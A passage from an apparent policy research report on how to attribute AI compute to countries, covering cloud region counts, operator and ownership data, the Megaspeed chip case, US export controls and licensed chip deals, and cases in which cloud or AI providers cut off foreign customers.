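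Subtracting the 2023 census from this one is not a sound way to measure growth. The earlier census listed AI chips in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, but the later one lists them in only one South American country, Brazil. The chip listed in each of the other three was the V100, which dates from 2017. China's count also fell, from 27 to 22, while the world's rose from 101 to 132. These declines seem more likely to come from a stricter definition of an AI chip than from providers removing so much hardware. The *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository* (Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for trends because it has yearly counts of nine providers' availability zones in each country from 2006 to 2025.

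### Operators and jurisdictional hooks

A government can claim authority over a data center abroad through the company that runs it. The legal ground for such a claim is called a jurisdictional hook. If Microsoft runs a data center in Germany, Germany has a claim because the building is on its territory, and the United States has one because the company is American.

*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) uses undersea cables to explain why company nationality has come to matter more. Groups of national telephone companies built the early fiber-optic cables, and nearly all of these came ashore at a few places in the United States and Britain, which gave those two governments leverage over them. Since 2010 the large cloud companies have increasingly built their own cables, which land in many more places, so the company's home government now has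 the most leverage. Data centers follow the same pattern. The paper also finds that countries with a history of conflict with the United States or China are much less likely to host cloud providers from the country they were in conflict with, which suggests that governments have some choice over who gains leverage over them.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite the US CLOUD Act of 2018, Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and China's National Intelligence Law. The two American laws can give the authorities access to data that American companies hold abroad, and observers think the Chinese law has a similar effect. These laws are weak evidence of control over compute, because reading what is on a server is a narrower power than deciding what the server does.

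*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to count hooks. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. The projects include existing and planned data centers, supercomputers and clouds, with a combined value of $360 billion. The data end in the third quarter of 2024. The researchers first asked an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the sources by hand. Because of that wording, the search may have missed commercial data centers that nobody describes as sovereign.

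They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. That puts a landlord that runs the building in the same category as a cloud company that controls the servers, although the two could do very different things in a crisis.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
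| Chinese, inside or outside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues add the American and Chinese shares to conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value. But the appendix to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* shows that Chinese companies' projects outside China make up only 1% of the value. The other 4% is in China, where those companies are domestic. The foreign share should therefore be about 49%, and the identified domestic share 15%.

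### How far American reach extends

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could have a hook in 76% of the world's compute. They take the 54% that stands in the United States and add the American-operated share of the other 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

This treats every project without a known operator as if no American company ran it. If American companies ran all of those projects, their share of the value outside the United States would be 48% + 36% = 84%, and the US reach would be 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.84) = 0.93. In a middle case, where the unidentified projects resemble the rest, American companies would run 75% of the value outside the United States, as they do among projects with a known operator, and the US reach would be about 89%. For AI projects alone, the same method gives 80% to 91%.

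The 54% is Synergy's figure, which is a poor starting point for AI for the reasons given earlier. Replacing it with the 72% of AI compute delivered to the United States since 2022 raises every result:

| Assumption about unidentified operators | American-operated share outside the US | US reach, starting from 54% | US reach, starting from 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None are American | 48% | 76% | 85% |
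| Same mix as the identified ones | 75% | 89% | 93% |
| All are American | 84% | 93% | 96% |

The higher figures in the last column cannot be right, because they leave only 4% to 7% of the world's AI compute beyond American reach, and about 10% of it is in China, where American companies are unlikely to operate much. The dataset has little information on China, so its operator shares fit the rest of the world better. If American companies run nothing in China, their share applies only to the 18% of AI compute outside both the United States and China, and American reach is between 81% (0.72 + 0.18 × 0.48) and 87% (0.72 + 0.18 × 0.84). This range is more believable, although it combines chip deliveries up to 2026 with operators recorded in 2024.

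All these figures measure possible legal claims. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may have claims on the same data center, and that whether any of them gains control depends on international agreements, the company's cooperation and the government's power to enforce its claim.

### Investment as a stand-in for compute

Richardson and colleagues weight projects by investment because few projects disclose their chips. This assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute everywhere, which they acknowledge is untrue because of bulk discounts and local construction costs. The amount also depends on the type of chip. At the prices in the smuggling cases described earlier, a mix of newer chips provides about 40% more compute than H100s for the same money. Many of the projects also had no reported AI use, so much of the investment may have gone to ordinary servers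 and storage.

Missing values are probably a bigger problem. Foreign operators from outside the United States and China run 12% of the projects, or about 93, yet their share of the value rounds to zero. If that were accurate, the 93 projects would cost less than $2 billion altogether, or about $20 million each. But Richardson and colleagues looked for large firms such as Orange, Telefónica and OVH, so more likely the operators never announced a figure for most of these projects. If American companies announce their spending more often than others, the weighting exaggerates their share, and even the 48% is not a firm lower bound.

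Counting projects instead of dollars is one way to test how much the result depends on the weighting. By that count, American companies operate between 18% and 71% of the projects outside the United States, and the original formula gives a reach of 62% to 87%. This method is also flawed, because it gives a small server room the same weight as a huge campus. But it lowers the bottom of the range from 76% to 62%, so the 76% depends heavily on the investment figures.

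The data are also old for such a fast-growing industry. If the world's AI capacity has kept growing 3.3-fold a year since September 2024, more than nine tenths of it was added after data collection ended. The dataset covers some of that growth because it includes planned projects, but 12% of all its projects had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations.

### Owners and headquarters

Epoch AI's ownership estimates avoid the investment problem because they count chips. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria because it wants to know which companies control compute. It may credit a technology company with chips that an outside investor or a data-center developer partly owns. When an AI developer such as Anthropic rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) makes clear that the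 data track ownership and not use, so they cannot show how much compute a ministry or an AI company has available.

The owner data do not record location, and they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A large remainder falls under "Other", which includes many neoclouds, the newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It also includes many "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for purchases that governments outside the United States support or arrange. Sovereign AI made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies seem to own most of those chips, so an analyst who took the label literally would credit governments with a lot of compute they do not own.

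Analysts usually assign a compute owner to the country where it is headquartered, which can hide who controls it. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counts the neocloud Nebius as Dutch and notes that it used to be the European branch of the Russian company Yandex. Classifying Nebius by headquarters captures its change of country, but establishing whether control also moved requires studying its shareholders, directors and lenders.

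A country's role in the wider industry also depends on whether one counts company headquarters or production sites. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), published by the University of Cambridge in November, divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-center capacity, and records which countries take part in each. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of the elements, but only one is produced or carried out there. Vietnam hosts four elements, including the assembly and testing of chips, but its companies supply only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link establishes government control. Their count also shares a weakness with the census of cloud regions, because a country gets the same credit for an element whether it has one small supplier or ten large ones.

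### Megaspeed

Different rules can assign the compute of Megaspeed, a neocloud registered in Singapore, to different countries. According to Thairath Online, Megaspeed runs data centers in countries including Malaysia and Indonesia and rents Nvidia chips to customers including Alibaba. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. US rules generally allow such rentals if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

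| Rule | Country it credits | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia, Indonesia and other host countries | Whether all the chips are there |
| Owner | Singapore | Whether the real control is in China |
| Operator | Singapore for the cloud service | Other companies run some of the buildings |
| User | China | Some chips may be idle |
| Supplier | United States | None, if the rule means the vendor |

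The doubt about location comes from an audit that Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000, or 37% of the total. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had counted every one. Nvidia has not said how many were in the warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

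If Nvidia's later statement is right, the missing chips were not in China when Nvidia found them. But chips in a warehouse are idle, so counting them as compute in use by Alibaba or anyone else would be wrong. An analyst who accepts the statement should count the 86,000 chips as installed in the host countries and the rest as stored until someone publishes the numbers.

Even if every chip were found, Megaspeed's ownership would still be in doubt. Nvidia says the company is wholly owned and operated outside China and has no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Grunewald recounts that reporters who visited its Singapore office in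 2025 found two employees and learned that most of its directors were based in China. Alibaba also reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

Internal records that Reuters reviewed suggest Alibaba's financial role was large. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts Megaspeed's contracts for Nvidia hardware at $13.3 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records include $3.6 billion of deposits from an Alibaba unit, equal to 27% of the contracts' value. A customer that pays such large deposits and holds the business as security may have more say over the chips than the registered owner. That is a reason to record who finances the chips, but it does not prove Alibaba owns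 them.

The choice of rule also changes China's total. If each of the 136,000 chips is about as fast as an H100, counting them all by user would add around 7% to the middle estimate of 1.9 million H100e for mainland China at the end of 2025. Some of that would be double counting, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate already draws on the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of the AI compute available to China, and a total based on location leaves out the rented chips.

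### Recording every basis separately

The safest coding rule is to give each block of chips its own row, with a separate column for each basis, and never to merge the columns into a single nationality. A block can be a cluster, a data center or a rental contract. The columns should cover:

- the country where the chips stand, and whether they are installed, stored or missing
- the registered owner, its ultimate parent and the headquarters of each
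- any lender or customer with a claim on the chips
- the company that runs the building and the company that sells the cloud service
- the users, with the share of capacity each one rents
- the chip vendor

Each entry needs a date and a source. If the user is unknown, the entry should stay unknown, because substituting the host country would present a lack of evidence as a finding about control. Totals can then be calculated for each basis, leaving out unknown entries for the lower bound and including them for the upper bound. Totals for different bases must not be added together, since the same chip appears in all of them.

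European law also treats location and ownership separately. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, each with its own requirements for European ownership and for keeping infrastructure in Europe. For research on power within a country, the columns should name organizations as well as countries. If a row lists the user only as "Malaysia", that user could be the army, a bank or a university, and of these only the army would be likely to help with a coup.

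## Reading export controls and licensed chip deals

Governments rarely publish who uses the AI chips in their country, but US export rules and licensed chip deals often name the organizations that may receive them. The US rules matter most because American companies sell most of the world's AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and grants the licenses. Its decisions show who may buy chips, but an analyst needs other evidence to find out who received them.

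### How the rules sort buyers

Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The main speed threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just above it at about 5,000, and leading AI chips released since then are far above it.

The rules sort destinations into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of them, including China, Iran and North Korea. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, and the chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country. Exports to groups D:1 and D:4 also need a license.

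The buyer's headquarters can matter more than the destination. Exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese, while an independent Singaporean company that rents chips to Alibaba does not. Megaspeed said it had the second arrangement.

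When a sale needs a license, the chance of getting one depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejects an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application without that presumption. BIS can also approve a recipient in advance. In October 2024 it extended a program for trusted buyers to data centers, so that exporters could ship to approved sites more quickly.

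### Changes from January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies faced few limits, while arms-embargoed countries and Macau could expect license denials. Every other country was in a middle tier and was capped at about 50,000 H100e through 2027, though the cap did not apply to specially approved companies.

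Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. An analyst who coded only the written regulations would record import caps on most of the world, even though those caps never took effect.

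In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits on speed and memory, including Nvidia's H200. In July the United States began allowing the United Arab Emirates government and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a license, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, call this a significant relaxation and say it is unclear what the United States got in return.

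The latest change is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19. It formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The rule also covers remote access to chips for the first time.

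| From | China | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, on paper | Bottom tier | Middle tier | Middle tier |
| May 2025, in practice | Presumption of denial | License needed | No license needed |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case for the H200 | License needed | No license needed |
| July 2026 | Same | No license for the government and approved companies | No license needed |
| November 2026 | Same, plus limits on remote access | No reported change | License needed, except for US-headquartered buyers |

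The UAE and Malaysia started in the same tier, then moved in opposite directions. A dataset with one entry per country per year would miss much of this, so each status needs start and end dates.

### Converting 12,000,000 TPP into chips

Until November, BIS did not count renting out a chip as exporting it. It took that position on cloud computing in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

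Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives about 758 H100s. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed used to calculate that TPP, but the higher figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. TPP excludes sparsity, so using the higher figure by mistake would halve the answer to 379. The plug-in card version of the H100 is slower, so it takes about 990 of those to reach the threshold.

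The limit is about 2,400 A100s or 300 B200s, so the number of chips a customer can rent without a license falls as chips improve. With servers and cooling, 760 H100s use about one megawatt, which is small by industry standards. OpenAI had more than 1,000 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The rule's stated aim is to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models, but its threshold also covers much smaller customers.

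Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that the capacity of several data centers is added together if a network joins them so that they share work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers without any of them crossing the threshold. That arrangement would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for inference.

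The control also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after it receives the chips. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, so a user's total chip rental does not show how much of it needs a license.

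Export controls also leave a gap for chips in the United States. Chinese companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Congress is considering a bill that would extend export controls to some foreign access to US-hosted chips (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

### Status attaches to companies as well as countries

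The new license requirement for the five countries does not apply to buyers headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Two companies in the same Malaysian business park can therefore have different rights to the same chip. Suppose each buyer below wants 1,000 H100s for a data center in Malaysia:

| Buyer | Who will use the chips | License needed? |
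|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Malaysian companies | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| Malaysian cloud company | Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysian cloud company | Alibaba, to train models | Yes, because of the destination and the use |
| Microsoft | Alibaba, to train models | Yes, because of the use |
| Alibaba subsidiary | Alibaba | Yes, because of its parent and the destination |

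No single code for Malaysia could describe all five cases. The analyst needs a separate entry for each class of buyer, and for each use when the use changes the result.

Suppliers can also be stricter than the law. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that companies selling Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they will not supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese firms, although the rule would allow about 760 H100s' worth. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia has asked the manufacturers of its AI servers to stop sending any to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If these reports are right, a Malaysian company with a valid license might still be unable to find a willing supplier.

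### Permitted and delivered H200s

China's H200 imports show how far apart permission and delivery can be. Under the January 2026 rule, shipments of each chip to China and Macau may total at most half of what the vendor has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, turns this into a number. It estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and that 85% went to US customers:

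2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Adding AMD's MI325X, the other chip that CNAS expected the government to approve, brings the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. The total could reach 2.3 million if officials allowed every type of chip eligible under the rule.

The 85% US share comes from the list of publicly known clusters, which covers only a small part of the world's compute. But the result doesn't depend much on this figure, since a US share of 70% would still allow 700,000 H200s. A bigger uncertainty is that the administration can change the cap or approve exports above it, as CNAS points out.

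Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, less than 5% of the permitted number. The Chinese government seems to have been the main obstacle. CNAS describes reports that Chinese customs officials told agents H200s could not enter and that the authorities told technology companies to avoid buying them "unless necessary".

The gap is much smaller if Hong Kong counts as China, as it does under US export rules. Adding the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting there would bring deliveries to 640,000, or 75% of the permitted number. Chinese companies on the mainland can use only 5% of the permitted number today, but they could soon have something closer to 75% if Beijing changed its mind.

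As a condition of these sales, every H200 for China has to pass through a US laboratory for testing, which lets the government collect a 25% import tariff on it. Trade records may therefore show the chip entering the United States before it leaves for China, so analysts need to subtract these re-exports from US imports.

CNAS considers the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. That judgment is convincing for the promises about end users, because a Chinese buyer can pass chips on or rent them out once they arrive. The laboratory test is easier to enforce, since officials can check whether a shipment was tested.

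### The Saudi and Qatari deals

In November 2025 the United States let Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the UAE each buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report, gives the limits. iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a software company's survey of published figures, names the recipients and identifies the chips as GB300s. If a GB300 is about as fast as a B200, each approval allowed up to roughly 88,000 H100e.

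Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund that the crown prince chairs. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that 50 of the planned 84 megawatts would serve an unnamed US customer. That would leave 34 megawatts for Humain and its other customers, enough for about 17,000 B200s. Crediting the whole site to the Saudi state would therefore overstate the compute it could readily use more than twofold. All of this capacity is still planned, so none of it counts as delivered yet.

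Qatar's deal is larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the state-owned AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centers that US companies operate in Qatar. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

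The announcement does not specify a chip model, so the amount of compute these numbers represent is uncertain. The full 300,000 chips would equal 300,000 H100e if they were H100s and 750,000 H100e if they were B200s, and chips released by 2028 could raise the total further. According to iFynx, nobody has reported a confirmed sale under the deal.

### Coding a permission

Seven fields capture most of what matters about a permission:

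| | H200s for China | UAE exemption | Humain | QAI | US-run sites in Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2025 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Legal status | License, case by case | No license needed | Approved | Approval promised | Approval promised |
| Volume cap | About 850,000 | None reported | 35,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Named recipient | None | Government, G42, Core42, Amazon, Apple, xAI and others | Humain | QAI | None |
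| Operator | Unknown | Varies | Unknown | Unknown | US companies |
| Conditions | US testing, customer screening | Approval of each company | Security and reporting | Security and customer checks | Security and customer checks |
| Delivered quantity | About 40,000 on the mainland | Unknown | Unknown | None confirmed | None confirmed |

Legal status should show whether a license has been issued or only promised. Commerce has agreed to authorize exports to Qatar, for example, but it can still delay or attach new terms. The volume cap should be recorded in the original document's unit, with any conversion to H100e in a separate column. The delivered quantity should be recorded with the chips' location, because "delivered" could describe chips sitting in a Hong Kong warehouse or running in Beijing.

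BIS does not publish individual licenses, so delivery figures have to come from customs data, company reports or site surveys. If none of these exists, the field should read "unknown". Entering the volume cap instead would have overstated mainland China's H200 imports about twentyfold.

### What status predicts

Whether the US permits chip sales to a country is a poor guide to how many chips that country has. Smugglers moved chips into China through 2025, mostly while US policy was to refuse such sales. The median estimate of the smuggled compute is about 16 times the compute of the H200s that reached the mainland after the policy changed. Demand, Beijing's import policy, and the supply of data centers and electricity all seem to matter as much as US permission.

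A country's export-control status is probably more useful for predicting who will hold its next chips. In the five newly restricted countries, a US cloud company can expand after some paperwork, while a local competitor has to wait for a license it may not get, so the American-run share of capacity there should rise. Analysts will be able to test this by repeating the census of cloud regions, but the rule took effect in November 2026 and has not had time to change much.

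Permission to buy chips can also strengthen a ruling group relative to everyone else in its country. The UAE exemption covers the government by name, while a company without approval still needs a license. The Saudi approval went to a company owned by a state fund, and the only Qatari organization named in Qatar's deal is a state company. A measure of national access would rise for all three countries, even if no independent university, newspaper or private company could buy chips.

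The 200,000 chips for US-run sites in Qatar could offset QAI's advantage if people outside the government can rent them, or add to it if the government becomes the main customer. The conditions Commerce has described cover physical security, remote access and customer identity, mostly to keep chips from reaching China. None limits what the Qatari government may do with its chips inside Qatar.

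## Testing whether a foreign provider can cut a country off

Export controls mostly affect the chips a country will get next. A foreign provider may also be able to disrupt the country's use of chips it already has, by closing accounts, switching off software or refusing to supply a model. Some of these methods work within minutes, while others might have no effect for a year.

### How a provider can stop capacity abroad

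In an ordinary cloud region, customers log in to management software that checks who they are, assigns them machines and starts their programs. The provider runs this software and can change it from another country.

| What the provider does | Time until it matters | What the host country could do |
|---|---|---|
| Closes an account | Minutes | Go to court, or use another supplier |
| Refuses access to a model by location or ownership | Minutes to hours | Switch to another model |
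| Disables the management software | Minutes to hours | Seize the site and install other software |
| Withholds encryption keys | At once, for locked data | Restore copies it can read |
| Withdraws staff | Days to weeks | Hire local engineers |
| Withholds updates | Weeks to months | Run old software and write its own fixes |
| Withholds spare parts | Months to years | Strip some servers to repair others |

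The well-documented cases involve only accounts and models, so the times for other kinds of cutoff are estimates based on how clouds work. For instance, if a provider disabled the management software, programs already running might keep running for some hours, but nobody could start new ones.

Seizing the data centre would not restore the service, because the disks would be encrypted and police would have no way to log in, even though the chips still worked. Engineers could wipe the servers and install open-source software and an open-weight model. This is realistic with Nvidia chips, which many people outside the big cloud companies know how to run, but would be much harder with Google's or Amazon's own chips. Some providers also fit their servers with security chips that check the software before the machine starts. A country with good engineers might get part of a site working in a few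 weeks, but its customers' data would probably be lost.

Losing access to spare parts does less damage than losing access to new chips. Suppose one chip in ten fails each year and the host cannot replace any. After a year it still has 90% of its compute, but if the world's capacity has grown 3.3-fold, its share of the world total is 27% of what it was (0.9 ÷ 3.3). Even with no failures, its share would have fallen to 30% of what it was.

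### Four cases

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a September 25 statement by Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. The company acted without a government order, under its own terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

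The cut-off came 50 days after the Guardian's report, and by then the recordings had apparently been moved. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance* cites the Guardian's sources as saying that the unit had held up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center, moved the data out of the country within days of the report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week would take a steady 106 gigabits per second, a high rate but one a large cloud customer could reach. Microsoft was also slow to find out what was happening. Smith said the company did not look at the customer's content during its review and that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

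The Indian refiner Nayara Energy lost its Microsoft services in July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned it over its Russian ownership. Staff could not reach their email or company data and switched to the Indian company Rediff for communication, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara also had to cut back refining, but the cause was a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners wanting to end their contracts, rather than the outage.

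Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored all services on July 30, just before the hearing. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) dates the suspension to July 28, while Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites Reuters sources who put it on the previous Tuesday, so the outage lasted either two days or eight. Nayara said that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend service. If so, an American company cut off an Indian customer because of its own reading of European rules, and a record of which governments have power over Indian computing should include the EU.

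The case of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), is harder to classify because it is disputed who closed his email account, though not that he lost it. President Trump sanctioned Khan in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his email, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Microsoft said it was in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of Khan, and that it never suspended services to the court itself.

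Microsoft later gave evidence about this to a British parliamentary committee, then apologized for an inaccuracy and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft still maintains that the court decided who had access. The safest entry is that a sanctioned official lost one account, with the decision-maker marked as disputed.

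The clearest case is from June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company was disabling both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and customers got it back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

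| Case | Who decided | What was cut | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 | Microsoft | Some cloud storage and AI services | Cybersecurity work |
| Nayara | Microsoft, citing EU sanctions | Email, Teams and company data | The refinery's physical equipment, as far as reported |
| ICC prosecutor | Disputed, after US sanctions | One official's account | Services to the court |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, with Anthropic extending the cut to Americans | Two models | Anthropic's other models |

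An order aimed at foreigners also took the models away from Americans, which harmed the United States. A future order may not have the same effect. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers.

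In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to counter the idea that Washington can remotely disable American technology abroad, according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). Foreign companies that had built their work around Fable 5 lost access to the model within hours of the June order, even though the order didn't disable any chips or data centers.

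### Government orders and company decisions

A dataset should record who made each decision, because that person or body can usually reverse it. Israel's defense ministry would have to persuade Microsoft, while Anthropic's foreign customers had to wait for the Commerce Department. Nayara falls between these cases because the EU's sanctions were public but Microsoft decided what they required. The dataset should therefore have separate codes for a direct order, a company's reading of a general law, and a company's own policy.

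US authorities' power to stop a cloud service comes from sanctions and export controls. The CLOUD Act, which often comes up in debates about cut-offs, only lets them obtain data, so a cloud can be well protected against the Act and still be easy to cut off.

### Sovereign cloud designs

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that promise to reduce a foreign provider's or government's power over the customer. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), concludes that most of these services change how customers depend on American companies without ending that dependence. HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which makes the conclusion more credible because it is unlikely to help those companies' marketing.

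The weakest design leaves the foreign provider in charge and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their data, but it can still close their accounts. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that the companies could be subject to such orders. A lawsuit might not keep the service running while the case is pending. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied the same day.

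Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud goes further by using **a local subsidiary**. It is physically and logically separate from Amazon's other infrastructure, and only EU residents operate it. But Amazon owns all of it through German companies. In a dispute, the staff in Germany would have to choose between their employer's instructions and a European government's.

When **a local operator runs licensed foreign software**, a domestic company controls the site and the logins. In France, the Thales majority-owned company S3NS runs on Google's software, and a joint venture called Bleu runs on Microsoft's. Meinhardt and colleagues say this arrangement blocks data requests under laws such as the CLOUD Act better than Amazon's design does. Google or Microsoft could not simply close customers' accounts, but the operator would still need updates from them and new chips from an American vendor.

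**A disconnected installation** runs on the customer's premises, cut off from the provider's global cloud and sometimes from the internet. Local staff with security clearance manage it. It gives the best protection against a remote shutdown, although Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are. The customer also has to bring in each new model or update by hand, and the provider can decline to supply the next one.

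**A fully domestic stack** would need local chips, software, models and operators. None of the non-American sovereign AI companies in the survey had one, because they all relied on foreign chips, cloud partnerships or models. China comes closest, but its companies still want Nvidia's chips. Tanner and colleagues consider a fully domestic stack structurally infeasible for most countries and recommend spreading dependence over several suppliers instead.

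### European rules

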